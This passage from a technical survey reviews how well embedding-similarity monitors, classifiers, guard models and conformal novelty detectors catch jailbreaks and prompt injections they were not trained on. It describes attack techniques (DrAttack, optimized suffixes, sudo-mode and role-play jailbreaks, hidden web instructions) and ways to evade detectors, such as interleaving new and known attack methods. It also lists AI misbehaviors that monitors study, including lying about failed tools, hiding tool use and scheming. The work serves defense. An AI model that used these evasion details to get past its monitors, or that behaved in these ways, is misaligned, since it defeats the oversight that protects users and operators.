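Ahmed and colleagues report what looks like a clear case of a misplaced threshold. They tested their Reflex-Guard classifier on DrAttack, which breaks up a harmful request and hides the parts in a harmless-looking template. This technique was absent from the classifier's training data. The classifier caught none of 60 DrAttack prompts at its default threshold of 0.25, but all of them at 0.03.

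A threshold of zero would also catch all of the attacks, so the result has to be judged alongside its false alarm rate. Ahmed and colleagues report that the highest score among 2,000 harmless prompts was 0.027, so none reached 0.03. If so, the classifier had ranked every attack above every harmless prompt, and the original threshold was simply too high.

However, the paper's other figures contradict this. At a threshold of 0.25, the classifier had a precision of 95.2% and a detection rate of 95.9%, which imply that it flagged roughly 5% or 6% of harmless prompts. Lowering the threshold to 0.03 can't reduce that rate. The paper also says that most DrAttack prompts scored between 0.019 and 0.023, below the 0.03 threshold that supposedly caught all of them. The false alarm rate at 0.03 is therefore unknown, but it is at least 5% if the precision figure is correct. The harmless test prompts also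 came from the same source as the harmless training prompts, so ordinary traffic would probably cause more false alarms, as it did for MTK.

Even if the perfect result were correct, it would depend on a threshold of 0.03 that Ahmed and colleagues found by looking at DrAttack scores. An operator who has never seen the attack has no reason to pick 0.03 over 0.10, and the classifier caught nothing at 0.07 or above. *When Benchmarks Lie* similarly reports that, with whole datasets held out, the best single threshold for its classifier was 0.01, not the default 0.5.

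Tehabsim and colleagues provide a better-documented example. Their SAA prompts end in a string of text that an attacker has optimized to break the model's safety training. On Llama-2, MTK caught only 11.4% of these prompts at a false alarm rate of 5.4%, but a slightly lower threshold would have caught all of them at a rate of 7.6%. On Llama-3, a detector called HiddenDetect had an AUROC of 0.090 on the same attack, meaning it scored a harmless prompt as more suspicious than an attack about 91% of the time. A threshold low enough to catch the attacks would flag almost all harmless traffic. An operator can't tell whether lowering the threshold would help until they have examples of the attack, and at that point the attack is no longer new.

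Changing the references can reorder the scores, which calibration can't do. Tehabsim and colleagues replaced 200 of MTK's 800 malicious references with prompts built like SAA attacks and reset the threshold for a 5% false-alarm rate. On Llama-3, detection of other SAA prompts rose from 0.2% to 100%, while average detection of the remaining eleven attack families fell from 78.5% to 72.7%. On Mistral, the same change lowered detection of SAA from 43.8% to 32.4% and of the other families from 47.2% to 9.5%. A nearest-reference monitor's results wouldn't vary so erratically, though it can also lose some detection of other attacks if a larger reference library forces a higher threshold.

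### A calibrated similarity is not a probability of harm

The people who rated the STS Benchmark judged whether two sentences mean the same thing, not whether they are dangerous. If a monitor gives a new prompt a calibrated score of 0.8, that means, at best, that people would rate its similarity to some stored attack at 0.8. A request for a phishing email could get that rating whether it came from a security trainer who wants a sample to show new employees or a criminal who wants one to send. Tacheny makes a similar point about semantic caches, where the calibrated score estimates how similar people would find two questions, not the probability that the stored answer is right.

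A cached answer can be wrong even when a new question exactly matches the stored one. *Similarity Is Not Validity* (2026) gives the example of a cache that has stored "the Matterhorn" as the answer to which mountain is the tallest in the Alps, so a user who asks the same question gets the wrong answer. Talukder and colleagues found a comparable problem in device software. Of the 40 pairs of functions they inspected, all rejected by their compatibility checks, 12 had a cosine of at least 0.90 even though none was interchangeable. One pair, with a cosine of 0.960, matched a function that reads a sensor with one that switches on a light and a buzzer. Because the sample contained only rejected pairs, it doesn't show how common such cases are, but it does show that two functions can have a very high cosine without being interchangeable.

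The probability of harm also depends on how common harm is. If $\pi$ is the share of harmful items in the traffic, $D$ the detection rate and $F$ the false alarm rate, the probability that an alarm is correct is

$$P(\text{harmful} \mid \text{flagged}) = \frac{\pi D}{\pi D + (1-\pi) F}$$

If a monitor catches 90% of harmful items and flags 1% of harmless ones, 91% of its alarms are correct when one item in ten is harmful, but only 8% are correct when one in a thousand is. The embeddings, cosines and human similarity ratings are the same in both cases.

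A builder can instead fit the map to labels of harm, using the same S-shaped curve. *ProbGuard* (2026) calibrates to measured outcomes. It takes the first few words of a language model's answer, lets the model finish the answer 16 times, and uses the results to estimate the risk that the answer turns out unsafe. A score fitted in this way does describe harm, but only for the kinds of prompts in the sample. In a monitor with a known-unsafe library, almost all the low-scoring items in the sample would be harmless, so the map would assign a low probability of harm to low scores. A new kind of harm that resembles nothing in the library would also score low and get the same low probability.

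Released detectors can be poorly calibrated when the kind of attack changes. *Confidently Wrong* (Biswas, 2026) tested three trained prompt-injection classifiers whose output is supposed to be the probability of an attack. It set each classifier's threshold for 1% false alarms on ordinary prompts, then kept that threshold for other kinds of attack, such as instructions hidden in emails and tables. The share of attacks missed ranged from 1% to 97%. In every test with enough misses to measure, the classifiers gave the missed attacks an average probability of 1% or less.

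A classifier can have a low overall calibration error and still be confidently wrong about attacks. On harmful instructions hidden in documents, one of the classifiers had an overall error of 0.062, but its error on the attacks alone was 0.907, because it rated most of them as almost certainly safe. Only 60 of the 838 test items were attacks, so even an error that large adds only about 0.065 to the overall average. The attack-only figure isn't a calibration error in the ordinary sense, since even a perfectly calibrated classifier gives some attacks a score below 100%.

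*Safety-Flag* (2026) found a similar mismatch between calibration and coverage in content moderation. Specialized safety models had an average calibration error of 0.13, compared with 0.205 for general language models, yet Llama Guard 3 missed 34.5% of harmful items and ShieldGemma missed 50.2%. ShieldGemma's policy covers only four types of harm, and it missed most of the harmful items in BeaverTails, a dataset with a wider range.

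## Experiments with attack prompts held out of the reference data

Researchers can't test a monitor on attacks that don't exist yet, but they can leave some known attacks out of a detector's training or reference data and check whether it flags them. The results depend heavily on what they leave out. Detectors that look nearly perfect when researchers leave out random prompts usually do worse when they leave out a whole dataset, and one classifier caught no attacks when the attack method was new to it. Almost all of these results come from trained classifiers and probes, so they are only indirect evidence about the nearest-reference rule.

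### Near-copies in a random split

Researchers usually pool their prompts, put a random 80% into the training or reference data, and test on the other 20%. This doesn't fairly imitate new attacks, because many jailbreaks are variants of one another. People copy a prompt that works, change the character's name or the question at the end, and post it again.

Researchers then add more copies by rewording prompts. Ahmed and colleagues turned 100 harmful instructions into 800 by translating them into another language and back and by swapping in synonyms. Tehabsim and colleagues found that the published prompts for SAA, the attack that appends an optimized string, all contain the same underlying request and differ mainly in the string. They built a second set with 850 different requests to test whether detectors recognized more than that one request.

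If a test prompt has $m$ near-copies in the pool, the chance that at least one of them lands in the reference data is

$$1 - 0.2^m$$

Suppose a random split puts 80% of a pool of attack prompts in the reference data. If a held-out prompt has one near-copy in the pool, the chance that the copy is in the reference data is 80%. With three near-copies, the chance that at least one is there is 99.2%, and with seven, as in a set of eight versions of one instruction, it is 99.999%. A random split of such a pool therefore tests whether a monitor recognizes rewordings, which is the easiest of the four degrees of novelty.

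### What each held-out design tests

Researchers can make the test harder by leaving out related prompts as a group. The table matches each design to the closest degree of novelty.

| Left out of the reference data | What usually stays in | Degree of novelty |
|---|---|---|
| Random prompts | Near-copies from the same collections | Paraphrase or new variant |
| A whole dataset | Other collections with similar methods and harms | Mostly new variants, in an unfamiliar style |
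| An attack method | The same harms, requested by other methods | New method for a known harm |
| A kind of harm | Other harms, perhaps with the same methods | New kind of harm |

The match for whole datasets is loose because two datasets may contain the same kind of request in different formats, or one may contain a technique that no other has. None of the experiments below tests the bottom row, which is the case of the bank customers who asked for gambling advice. In the experiments that leave out a "category", the word refers to a type of attack, such as jailbreaks or hidden instructions, and the other categories can still contain requests for the same harms.

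A held-out test also needs enough harmless prompts. *Do You Really Need a GPU to Guard Your LLM?* (2025) uses four collections of jailbreaks for training and five others, with different phrasing and structure, for testing. About 97% of the 3,296 test prompts are jailbreaks, which leaves roughly 100 harmless ones. One mistake on these changes the false alarm rate by about one percentage point, so the test can't show whether a detector would meet a limit of 1%.

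### Whole datasets held out

*When Benchmarks Lie*, by Max Fomin of the security company Zenity, measures how much the choice of test matters. Fomin pooled 18 datasets totaling 105,000 prompts, 47% of them malicious. The prompts include plain harmful requests, jailbreaks, hidden instructions, attempts to extract a password, and ordinary instructions and emails. Fomin trained logistic regression probes on the activations of each of four language models.

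Fomin then tested the probes in two ways. Cross-validation splits the pool into five random parts, trains on four, tests on the fifth, and repeats this until every part has had its turn. In the harder test, each dataset in turn is absent from training and serves as the test set. (Fomin merged two password datasets, so there were 17 rounds.)

| Language model | AUROC, cross-validation | AUROC, whole datasets held out |
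|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-27B | 0.999 | 0.920 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.996 | 0.912 |
| Qwen-3.5-4B | 0.998 | 0.845 |
| Qwen-3.5-2B | 0.998 | 0.829 |

The Llama probe wrongly ordered 1 out of 250 pairs of one malicious and one harmless prompt in cross-validation, and 22 out of 250 when whole datasets were held out. Fomin reports gaps of 8.0 to 16.5 points between the two scores across the four models, although the rounded scores for the smallest Qwen model differ by 16.9 points.

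Some of the gap may come from how the test combines scores. Eleven of the 17 datasets are entirely malicious or entirely harmless, so AUROC can't be computed for each of them separately. Fomin pooled the scores from all the rounds, which puts scores from 17 slightly different probes on one scale. But the problem also appears within single datasets. In the six that contain both kinds of prompt, the Llama probe's AUROC ranged from 0.655 to 0.994.

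Six datasets came with official test sets, so Fomin could compare the probe's accuracy on each dataset with and without other prompts from that dataset in the training data. The difference ranged from 1.2 to 25.4 percentage points. On attempts to extract a password, accuracy was 99.5% when the probe had trained on similar attempts and 79.4% when it hadn't. These comparisons are approximate because the two figures for each dataset come from different samples.

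The variation between datasets should worry an operator more than the average drop. At the default cutoff, the Llama probe caught 98.9% of the attacks in InjecAgent, a dataset of instructions hidden in the results of software tools, while the probe for the smallest Qwen model caught none. The Llama probe caught 90.8% of the plain harmful requests in AdvBench but 42.8% of those in HarmBench. On unfamiliar harmless text, it wrongly flagged 0.4% of one set of ordinary instructions and 17.4% of emails from the energy company Enron.

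The AUROC of 0.912 also came with modest detection rates when false alarms were kept low. With the cutoff set for a 3.0% false-alarm rate on harmless datasets, the Llama probe caught 55.6% of jailbreaks and 54.1% of password attempts. At a 0.4% false-alarm rate, it caught 20.4% and 11.5%, respectively.

Fomin next left out whole categories of attack. This lowered overall accuracy by another 2.6 points and AUROC by 2.8, though the effect varied widely.

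| Category | Accuracy, one dataset held out | Accuracy, whole category held out |
|---|---|---|
| Plain harmful requests | 71.1% | 44.6% |
| Jailbreaks | 70.8% | 69.8% |
| Hidden instructions | 62.3% | 61.6% |
| Harmless prompts | 94.2% | 90.5% |

AdvBench and HarmBench are close to each other in the model's activations, so training on either one helped the probe recognize the other, and leaving out both removed that help. Neither of the two jailbreak datasets had helped the probe much with the other, perhaps because one is multilingual and the other mostly isn't. Some of the datasets that Fomin classifies as mixed also contain jailbreaks and apparently stayed in training, so the probe may never have been without jailbreak examples. Either way, an attack's category is a poor guide to which training examples will help a detector, because examples from the same category help if they are close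 to the attack in the activations but may not help otherwise.

### Recognizing the source instead of the attack

A classifier can do well in cross-validation without learning much about attacks. If all the prompts from one dataset are malicious and all those from another are harmless, it can get the labels right by recognizing the dataset. Fomin tested how easy that is by training a classifier to identify which dataset a prompt came from. Guessing would be right 5.6% of the time. The classifier was right 89.1% of the time using the Llama model's final-layer activations, and 96.6% using features from a sparse autoencoder, a network that splits activations into many separate features.

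Among the 50 autoencoder features that mattered most to the attack detector on Llama, 28% lost at least half of their weight, or changed sign, when one particular dataset was missing from training. Fomin calls these features shortcuts but doesn't claim that they cause the gap, because when they were removed, other features took over their role and the average AUROC changed by only 0.1 points.

Fomin tried seven standard repairs, including training the detector to hide the source from a second classifier and giving small datasets more weight, but none came close to closing the gap. The best raised accuracy by 0.7 points. The worst, which deleted the 16 directions that best identified the dataset, lowered it by 1.75 points on average, but the effect varied widely. Accuracy rose by 21.4 points on a set of attacks sent by email and fell by 34.4 points on InjecAgent. Deleting 16 random directions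 had almost no effect, so the directions that reveal a prompt's source must also carry information about whether it is an attack. Deleting strong directions from an embedding space improved similarity rankings on crowded encoders, but a builder who does this could see the same mixture of gains and losses.

In ordinary text embeddings, two prompts from the same dataset had an average similarity of 0.635, compared with 0.545 for prompts from different datasets. So in cosine matching, a prompt can be close to a stored attack partly because both come from the same dataset.

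A difference of 0.09 can have a large effect on how often similarity scores cross a threshold. Suppose the scores for both kinds of pair follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.08, an invented value. A reference from the prompt's own dataset would then exceed a threshold of 0.80 about 2% of the time, compared with about 0.07% for a reference from another dataset. The first would be more than 25 times as likely to raise an alarm, even if neither had anything to do with the prompt's purpose.

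A benchmark can favor a known-unsafe monitor because the test attacks often share a source with the monitor's library, while the harmless prompts come from somewhere else. In a live service, new attacks and harmless requests arrive through the same channel, in the same formats and often on the same subjects, so similarity of source no longer separates them. Adding attacks from that service to the library also brings the library closer to the service's harmless requests. Matching on a summary of each attack's strategy, instead of its text, might weaken this effect.

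The averages don't show how much of the extra similarity comes from style and how much from subject. The prompts in a dataset of harmful requests resemble each other in both, and a monitor should respond to some of that similarity. Exact copies are a smaller concern. Fomin found that 10.5% of prompts had an exact duplicate in another dataset, but all of these were harmless, so no held-out attack had an exact copy in the training data.

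### A distance rule on held-out datasets

Fomin also tested a detector that finds the center of the malicious activations and the center of the harmless ones, then assigns each new prompt to the closer center by Mahalanobis distance. With whole datasets held out, the detector was right 76.0% of the time, compared with 81.8% for the trained probe.

The distance rule was slightly better than the probe on plain attacks, catching 94.4% of AdvBench, and it wrongly flagged only 7.3% of the Enron emails. It did worse than the probe overall, almost entirely because of hidden instructions. On BIPIA, a dataset that inserts instructions into emails, code and tables, its accuracy was 32.0%, compared with 63.1% for the probe. On the attacks sent by email, its accuracy was 34.0%, compared with 71.4% for the probe.

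A likely reason is that the distance is computed from the whole text, and an instruction at the end of a long, harmless email is only a small part of it. A cosine monitor that embeds the whole email would have the same problem. But length can't be the full explanation, because InjecAgent's instructions are also hidden in other material and the distance rule caught all of them.

### Early classifiers on text embeddings

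Researchers were training classifiers on text embeddings before they began to hold out whole datasets. In *Embedding-based classifiers can detect prompt injection attacks*, Ayub and Majumdar (2024) gathered 553,185 prompts, about 97% of them from a single collection. They removed duplicates, embedded the remaining 467,057 prompts with three models, and split them at random. Their nine classifiers had AUROCs between 0.608 and 0.764, which is weak for such an easy test. When they reduced the embeddings to two dimensions, they saw no clear separation between malicious and harmless prompts.

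Galinkin and Sablotny also tested their embedding classifiers on outside datasets. One, a random forest (a vote among many decision trees), missed 4.4% of the jailbreaks in JailbreakHub and 81.3% of those in ToxicChat. The researchers who created JailbreakHub also collected most of the jailbreaks in the training data. Datasets with different names can be nearly the same test, so a builder has to trace where the prompts came from before calling a dataset new. Galinkin and Sablotny didn't report results for their nearest-entry lookup on either outside dataset.

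### New attack methods

*Machine Learning for Detection and Analysis of Novel LLM Jailbreaks* (Hawkins, Pramar and colleagues, 2025) reports the most encouraging result. The researchers sorted jailbreaks by strategy and fine-tuned BERT, a small language model, to recognize them, leaving a different strategy out of training each time.

| Strategy left out | What the prompt does | Detection rate |
|---|---|---|
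| Superior model | Tells the model to act as a more powerful one | 100% |
| Sudo mode | Claims an administrator's unrestricted access | 100% |
| Simulated jailbreaking | Asks the model to act as if someone had already removed its restrictions | 96% |
| Character role-play | Gives the model a part to play | 96% |
| Ethical appeal | Offers a moral argument for breaking the rules | 92% |

The model missed 8% of ethical appeals when they were held out of training, almost five times the 1.7% of jailbreaks that the same kind of model missed in random splits. Hawkins and colleagues conclude that the more distinct a strategy is, the less likely the detector is to catch it. The first three strategies in the table belong to one family, so leaving out any one of them kept two similar strategies in training, while ethical appeal had no similar strategies there.

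Their conclusion is consistent with the geometry, but results from five strategies are weak evidence for it. Role-play was the most common strategy, so leaving it out also left the least training data, which could explain its 4% miss rate. The strategy labels are also uncertain, because classifiers with an accuracy somewhat above 80% assigned most of them. Each wrong label could leave an example of the supposedly unseen strategy in the training data.

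The wording of the held-out strategies also wasn't very new. Jailbreaks of many kinds mention ChatGPT, OpenAI and ethical guidelines. A classifier based only on which words occur missed 4.2% of jailbreaks in random splits. When Hawkins and colleagues used BERT's embeddings without fine-tuning, the best classifier on top of them missed 18.9%. A similarity monitor uses an encoder that hasn't been fine-tuned on attacks, so the high detection rates in the table may not apply to it.

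Results were much worse in *WAInjectBench* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025), a study of attacks on AI agents that browse the web. The researchers trained a detector of Ayub and Majumdar's design, with a compact encoder and logistic regression, on 500 ordinary prompt injections and 500 harmless texts. It flagged none of the 991 malicious texts from web attacks and none of the 2,707 harmless texts.

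Lowering the threshold would have helped little, because Liu and colleagues report AUROCs between 0.52 and 0.61 for the detectors with adjustable thresholds. They then trained the classifier on half of the examples from one web attack, in which the attacker posts instructions on a site such as Reddit. It caught 90% of the other half and none of the examples from any other attack. But the training data held only 42 malicious posts against more than 1,300 harmless texts. That imbalance makes a classifier less likely to flag anything, so the attacks may have more in common than these results suggest.

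These two experiments differ mainly in how much the new attacks resembled the old ones. Hawkins and colleagues left one way of talking a chatbot out of its rules out of the reference data and kept several others. The web attacks included fake image captions, pop-ups and form fields, some of which contained no explicit instruction. Even a judge built on GPT-4o caught none of these, though it caught 96% of the malicious web text in one of the other attacks.

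MTK is closer to a similarity monitor because it compares each prompt with stored examples. Its malicious examples came from AdvBench and two other collections of harmful requests, so the twelve jailbreak families that Tehabsim and colleagues tested were mostly new methods for known harms. On Llama-3, MTK caught most attacks from eleven of the families but almost none from SAA. A monitor can therefore catch many jailbreaks using stored examples that contain no jailbreak technique, but its average detection rate did not predict how it would do on SAA.

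### Guard models on newly written prompts

Accuracy also drops on new prompts for guard models, which are language models fine-tuned to label prompts as safe or unsafe. They read the full text and have no reference library. *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (Young, 2025) compared their accuracy on 1,300 prompts from public datasets with their accuracy on 145 newly written ones. It fell for all nine models in the comparison, by 6.5 to 57.2 percentage points. Qwen3Guard-8B, the best model on public prompts, fell the most, from 91.0% to 33.8%.

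Those accuracy figures depend on the share of harmless prompts as well as on how well a model detects attacks, and about 500 of the public prompts are harmless but only 10 of the new ones are. A guard model that lets almost everything through gets the harmless prompts right, so its accuracy falls on the new set even if it detects attacks just as well as before. The larger version of Llama Guard 3 fell from 51.1% to 24.8% accuracy, but Young's totals imply that it caught about 22% of the harmful public prompts and 19% of the harmful new ones, so its detection barely changed. For Qwen3Guard, the totals imply that detection fell from 91% to about 30%, which explains most of its drop in accuracy. For WildGuard, another strong model, they imply a fall in detection from 85% to 38%.

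Young suspects that developers trained some of the models on the public prompts, but notes that this is unproven. The new prompts were also inherently harder. Many set the request in a business or research context. In one, a supposed supplier asks how to get into a company's vendor database. On the 28 business prompts, the guard models were wrong 96.8% of the time, though some of those errors are debatable. One printed example is a question about what security mechanisms protect against social engineering, which a guard model could reasonably allow. A similarity monitor would have trouble with such prompts too, because they are worded much like ordinary office questions.

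### Tests of the nearest-reference rule itself

No published experiment appears to have removed a whole category of attack from a library of known unsafe examples and then measured how well the plain nearest-reference rule detects that category. Jaiswal and colleagues write that similarity matching is good at detecting paraphrased and restructured attacks but weak against new ones. Such an experiment would show how much an attack can differ from the references before similarity matching misses it.

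Existing direct tests use easier or less controlled designs. Alanova and colleagues took their English test prompts from the same dataset as their library. Galinkin and Sablotny tested their lookup, which also stored harmless prompts, only on random splits. Its F1 score still varied between 0.74 and 0.86 across those splits.

*Enhancing Security in LLM Applications* (2025) tests the lookup scanners in Vigil and Rebuff, two security tools that compare a prompt with stored attacks. It scores them on 12,000 prompts and compares classes of attempts to make a model reveal its hidden instructions. However, a class is new to a scanner only if the scanner's database contains no examples of it. The study also derives the best thresholds from the same 12,000 prompts, which favors the scanners.

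Reflex-Guard's five-nearest-neighbor classifier caught 86.0% of harmful prompts, the lowest rate of the seven classifiers that Ahmed and colleagues tested, and 96.3% of its alarms were correct, the highest share. The 86.0% probably comes from a random split of the data, so it probably doesn't measure how well the classifier catches prompts from datasets absent from training. Ahmed and colleagues say the harmful test prompts came from such datasets, but they also call the test "in-distribution". The accuracy, precision and detection rate they report are consistent with each other only if about 51% of the test prompts were harmful. That is the share in their whole pool, whereas the test set they describe is 56% harmful.

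*Jailbreak Detection on Large Language Models via Contrastive Prototype Structures* (2026) tests a related method, which measures a prompt's distance from prototypes, points that each stand for a group of examples. It was more accurate than a trained classifier in eight of 12 transfers from one dataset to another, and 1.59 percentage points more accurate on average across all 12. But both methods flagged more harmless prompts than most services could tolerate. On average, the prototype method flagged 32.6% of harmless prompts and missed 26.1% of harmful ones, while the classifier flagged 47.3% and missed 16.7%.

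Removing a category's references can only lower scores, so at a fixed threshold the monitor can't catch more of that category than before. How much less it would catch is unknown. The false alarm rate can't rise either, so the operator may be able to lower the threshold and recover some of the lost detection.

The results from probes and classifiers show that random splits of these prompt collections inflate scores. The cause lies largely in the collections, so a similarity monitor tested on them would probably get inflated scores too. These results don't establish how far its scores would drop on held-out attacks, which could be less or more than the 8.0 to 16.5 points that Fomin found. The nearest-reference rule isn't fitted to labels, so it can't learn that a certain email format means "harmless". But it also can't learn to ignore the format, and the similarity figures of 0.635 and 0.545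 show that source affects its scores.

Embeddings may still be useful even when a classifier trained on them fails. Logistic regression can miss a web attack that lies fairly close to a stored injection if the boundary it learned runs between them. A nearest-reference monitor might flag that attack, but nobody has measured how many false alarms it would also raise. Conversely, a fine-tuned BERT's success on unseen strategies is little evidence that an encoder trained for general search would succeed too.

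A researcher could run the missing test with Fomin's datasets by building a reference library from the malicious prompts, removing one type of attack at a time, and measuring how well the monitor detects that type with and without its references. The six datasets that contain both malicious and harmless prompts would be the most useful, because setting the threshold on harmless prompts from the same source would keep the monitor from scoring well by recognizing a prompt's source.

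## Experiments that flag whatever resembles no known case

The reverse design flags whatever is far from known cases, so it needs no example of a new attack. A library of known-normal cases works this way, and so does the k-th-neighbor rule from image recognition. The known cases can also be attacks, if the operator wants to tell new kinds of attack from old ones.

Flagging whatever resembles no known case assumes that unsafe items look unusual and that most of the unusual items are worth reviewing, but neither is certain. A polite request for a stranger's home address can look like ordinary office correspondence, and a request for an Icelandic poem about tax law is unusual but harmless.

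### Whether unsafe items look unusual

Ganguly, Sankar and colleagues (2026) argue in *Trust The Typical* that an attack prompt has to deviate from ordinary language to exploit a model's weaknesses. Their detector, T3, works much like a known-normal library of text embeddings. It uses three encoders to embed harmless instructions from a collection of about 40,000, and draws a ball around each embedding, just large enough to reach its k nearest neighbors. Its measurements of a new prompt include whether any of these balls contains the prompt and how many do. T3 flags the prompt if its measurements are rare among harmless prompts.

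T3 did very well on collections of hate speech and insults. On one, OffensEval, it had an AUROC of 0.994 and could catch 95% of the harmful texts while flagging 2.0% of harmless ones. On prompts that ask an assistant for something harmful, its AUROC ranged from 0.58 to 0.97, depending on the benchmark and the version of T3. To catch 95% of the prompts in JailbreakBench, it had to flag at least 45% of harmless prompts.

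The test design probably explains part of this difference. The harmful texts came from each benchmark, but the harmless ones always came from the same collections of assistant instructions. OffensEval consists of tweets, so a detector could do well on it just by distinguishing tweets from instructions. T3's results in other languages have a similar weakness. Although Ganguly and colleagues fitted T3 only to English text, its AUROC on toxic prompts was at least 0.95 in all 14 languages of one benchmark. But if the harmless texts were in English, as the paper's description suggests, these scores don't show how often T3 would flag a harmless question in French.

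Ganguly and colleagues also ran nine older detection methods on text embeddings, and some results contradict the idea that attacks look unusual. On AdvBench, the collection of plain harmful requests, seven of the nine had an AUROC below 0.5, which is worse than guessing, and the lowest was 0.27. AdvBench requests are short, grammatical and to the point, so they may lie nearer the center of the data than a rambling harmless question does.

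Feng, Srivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs*, tested flagging unfamiliar conversations as a way to catch misbehavior by the model itself as well as jailbreaks. They trained guard models on safe and unsafe conversations that left out seven kinds of failure. They then combined each guard model's score with two measures of unfamiliarity. One is the Mahalanobis distance between a conversation's activations and those of safe training conversations. The other is perplexity, which measures how poorly a language model trained on safe conversations predicts the text.

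The table gives detection rates for a guard model with 9 billion parameters. Each monitor's threshold was set to flag 1% of safe conversations of the familiar kind.

| Misbehavior left out of training | Guard model alone | With both measures |
|---|---|---|
| Answers to jailbreaks | 46.3% | 70.0% |
| Lying about missing or failed tools | 0.6% | 0.7% |
| Hiding the use of tools | 2.8% | 2.2% |
| Writing insecure code | 0.0% | 0.6% |
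| Scheming (noticing a test and planning later harm) | 37.1% | 51.4% |
| Extreme flattery | 49.9% | 59.9% |
| Trying to control the user | 82.7% | 89.7% |
| Average | 31.3% | 39.2% |

The unfamiliarity measures helped most with jailbreaks and scheming and hardly at all with tools and code. According to Feng and colleagues, part of the problem is that perplexity is averaged over the whole conversation, so one false sentence about a failed tool barely changes it. Adding only the Mahalanobis distance worked slightly better on the three difficult kinds, but caught only 1.8% to 8.5% of them.

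In a different model family, a guard model with 1.5 billion parameters plus unfamiliarity measures did at least as well as a guard model about 20 times its size that didn't use them. Training on more kinds of misbehavior helped with some of the kinds still left out of training, such as scheming and hidden tool use, but made little difference for most.

### Finding a new attack method among known ones

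Qian, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Unseen Jailbreak Sources*, built a detector that checks whether any known attack method explains a run of recent attack prompts. It reads the activations that each prompt produces in the model under attack and reduces them to at most 32 numbers, keeping the directions along which known attacks vary most. For each known method $k$, it then computes the prompt's squared Mahalanobis distance from that method's average:

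$$S_k(x) = (z - \mu_k)^\top \Sigma_k^{-1} (z - \mu_k)$$

Here $z$ is the reduced vector for prompt $x$, $\mu_k$ is the average vector for method $k$, and $\Sigma_k$ measures how much that method's prompts vary in each direction.

The same distance can be common for one method and rare for another. The detector therefore compares it with the distances of $n_k$ other prompts from method $k$, which Qian and colleagues held back for calibration. The result is a conformal p-value:

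$$p_k(x) = \frac{1 + \#\{i : S_k(x_{k,i}) \ge S_k(x)\}}{n_k + 1}$$

The count in the numerator is the number of held-back prompts $x_{k,i}$ that are at least as far from the average as the new prompt. If 4 of 99 held-back prompts are at least that far away, the p-value is (4 + 1)/(99 + 1), or 0.05. A small p-value is evidence that the new prompt didn't come from method $k$.

A prompt made with one known method usually has small p-values for all the others, so evidence against a single method means little. The detector averages $-\log p_k$ over the last ten prompts for each method, then takes the smallest of these averages:

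$$C_t = \min_k \frac{1}{10} \sum_{r=t-9}^{t} -\log p_k(x_r)$$

It raises an alarm when $C_t$ stays at or above a threshold for three prompts in a row. If the prompts come from a known method, the average for that method is about 1. The main test used a threshold of 2.556, which corresponds to a typical p-value of about 0.08 for the method that fits best.

### What the conformal guarantee covers

The guarantee limits false alarms. If a new prompt comes from method $k$, its distance is equally likely to take any rank among the $n_k + 1$ distances. For any $u$ between 0 and 1, it follows that

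$$P\big(p_k(x) \le u\big) \le u$$

This holds for any distance measure, and the activations needn't follow a bell curve. But it requires exchangeable data, meaning that swapping the new prompt with any held-back one wouldn't change any probabilities. An attacker who adjusts a known method after each refusal breaks this condition.

If the library contains known-normal items and the held-back items are harmless ones instead of attacks, the formula amounts to setting a threshold on a sample of harmless traffic, as an operator can do after switching encoders. The formula gives no minimum detection rate in either case.

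For the full alarm rule, Qian and colleagues prove a separate limit that assumes independent prompts from one known method. With ten-prompt averages and three crossings in a row, it is

$$P(\text{alarm at a given step}) \le \exp\left(-\frac{21.95\,(\tau - \mu)^2}{(\log(n_k + 1))^2}\right)$$

where $\tau$ is the threshold and $\mu$ is the average of $-\log p_k$ for prompts from that method. With $\tau = 2.556$, $\mu = 1$ and 100 held-back prompts, the limit is about 8% per step, which is no use over a stream of 1,000 prompts. The low false alarm rates in the experiments therefore come from the choice of threshold. Qian and colleagues tuned it on streams of known attacks so that at most 1% of the streams from a single method raised an alarm.

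### Results on eleven attack methods

The experiments covered four language models and eleven attack methods, from optimized strings to jailbreaks written by people. Qian and colleagues left out one method at a time and varied the prompt collection, the model and the random seed, for 330 configurations in total. Halfway through each stream of 1,000 prompts, the attacker switched from a known method to the one left out.

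The detector flagged 45.8% of these switches, and a variant that adds up evidence over the whole stream flagged 64.8%. Neither raised an alarm in any of the 1,835 streams that stayed with one known method. The true rate of false alarms is probably above zero, because the ten-prompt version raised 10 in 2,425 shorter streams when Qian and colleagues divided the same data differently.

Methods far from every known method were much easier to detect. Across the eleven methods, separation from the nearest known method correlated at 0.98 with the detection rate. The theory predicts this, but the correlation is less impressive than it sounds because Qian and colleagues computed the separation from the detector's own p-values on the same pool of test prompts. An operator also can't use the separation to predict whether the detector will catch a future attack, since computing it requires examples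 of that attack.

In a test with shorter streams, a version that used the raw average distance to the nearest stored prompts detected 15.7% of switches to a new method, compared with 46.6% for the version that converted that distance to a p-value. A likely reason is that prompts from some methods are more spread out than those from others, so one distance threshold can't suit them all.

An attacker can also hide a new method among old ones. The detector caught 45% of the new segments when the attacker alternated between a new and a known method every 12 prompts, and 8% when the attacker switched every three prompts. Even with the faster switching, the detector raised at least one alarm during a new segment in 61% of the streams.

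All of these streams contained only attack prompts, so the experiments show that the detector can find new attack methods but don't test whether it can find harm among ordinary requests. A question about cooking pasta is probably also far from every known attack, so it could add to the evidence for an alarm. A service would first need another filter to pick out the attacks, and any new attack the filter missed would never reach the detector.

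Qian and colleagues also replayed attack streams through existing safeguards with the new detector added. Adding MTK, the detector that compares a prompt's neighbors in each layer, raised the share of successful attacks that the system intercepted from 39.7% to 47.1%. The cumulative variant raised it to 49.7%. These figures assume that sending a prompt to stricter review always prevents harm. The replay included no ordinary requests, so it doesn't show how many of those the combined system would have sent to review.

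### How a fixed detector ages

The need for novelty detection depends on how quickly attacks change. Piet, Chow and colleagues (2025), in *JailbreaksOverTime*, assembled 3,900 jailbreaks and 19,650 harmless prompts dated from February to December 2023. They fine-tuned a small language model to recognize jailbreaks from the first month and then left it unchanged. Over the next nine months, the share of jailbreaks it missed rose from 0.2% to 5.5%.

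Retraining the detector each week on its own labels solved most of this problem. At a 0.1% false alarm rate, the retrained detector caught 99.7% of jailbreaks, compared with 95.8% for the fixed one, and retraining on human labels did no better. But the dataset makes this easier, because about 3,000 of the jailbreaks reuse just 76 templates with different harmful requests, so many of the later jailbreaks resembled earlier ones.

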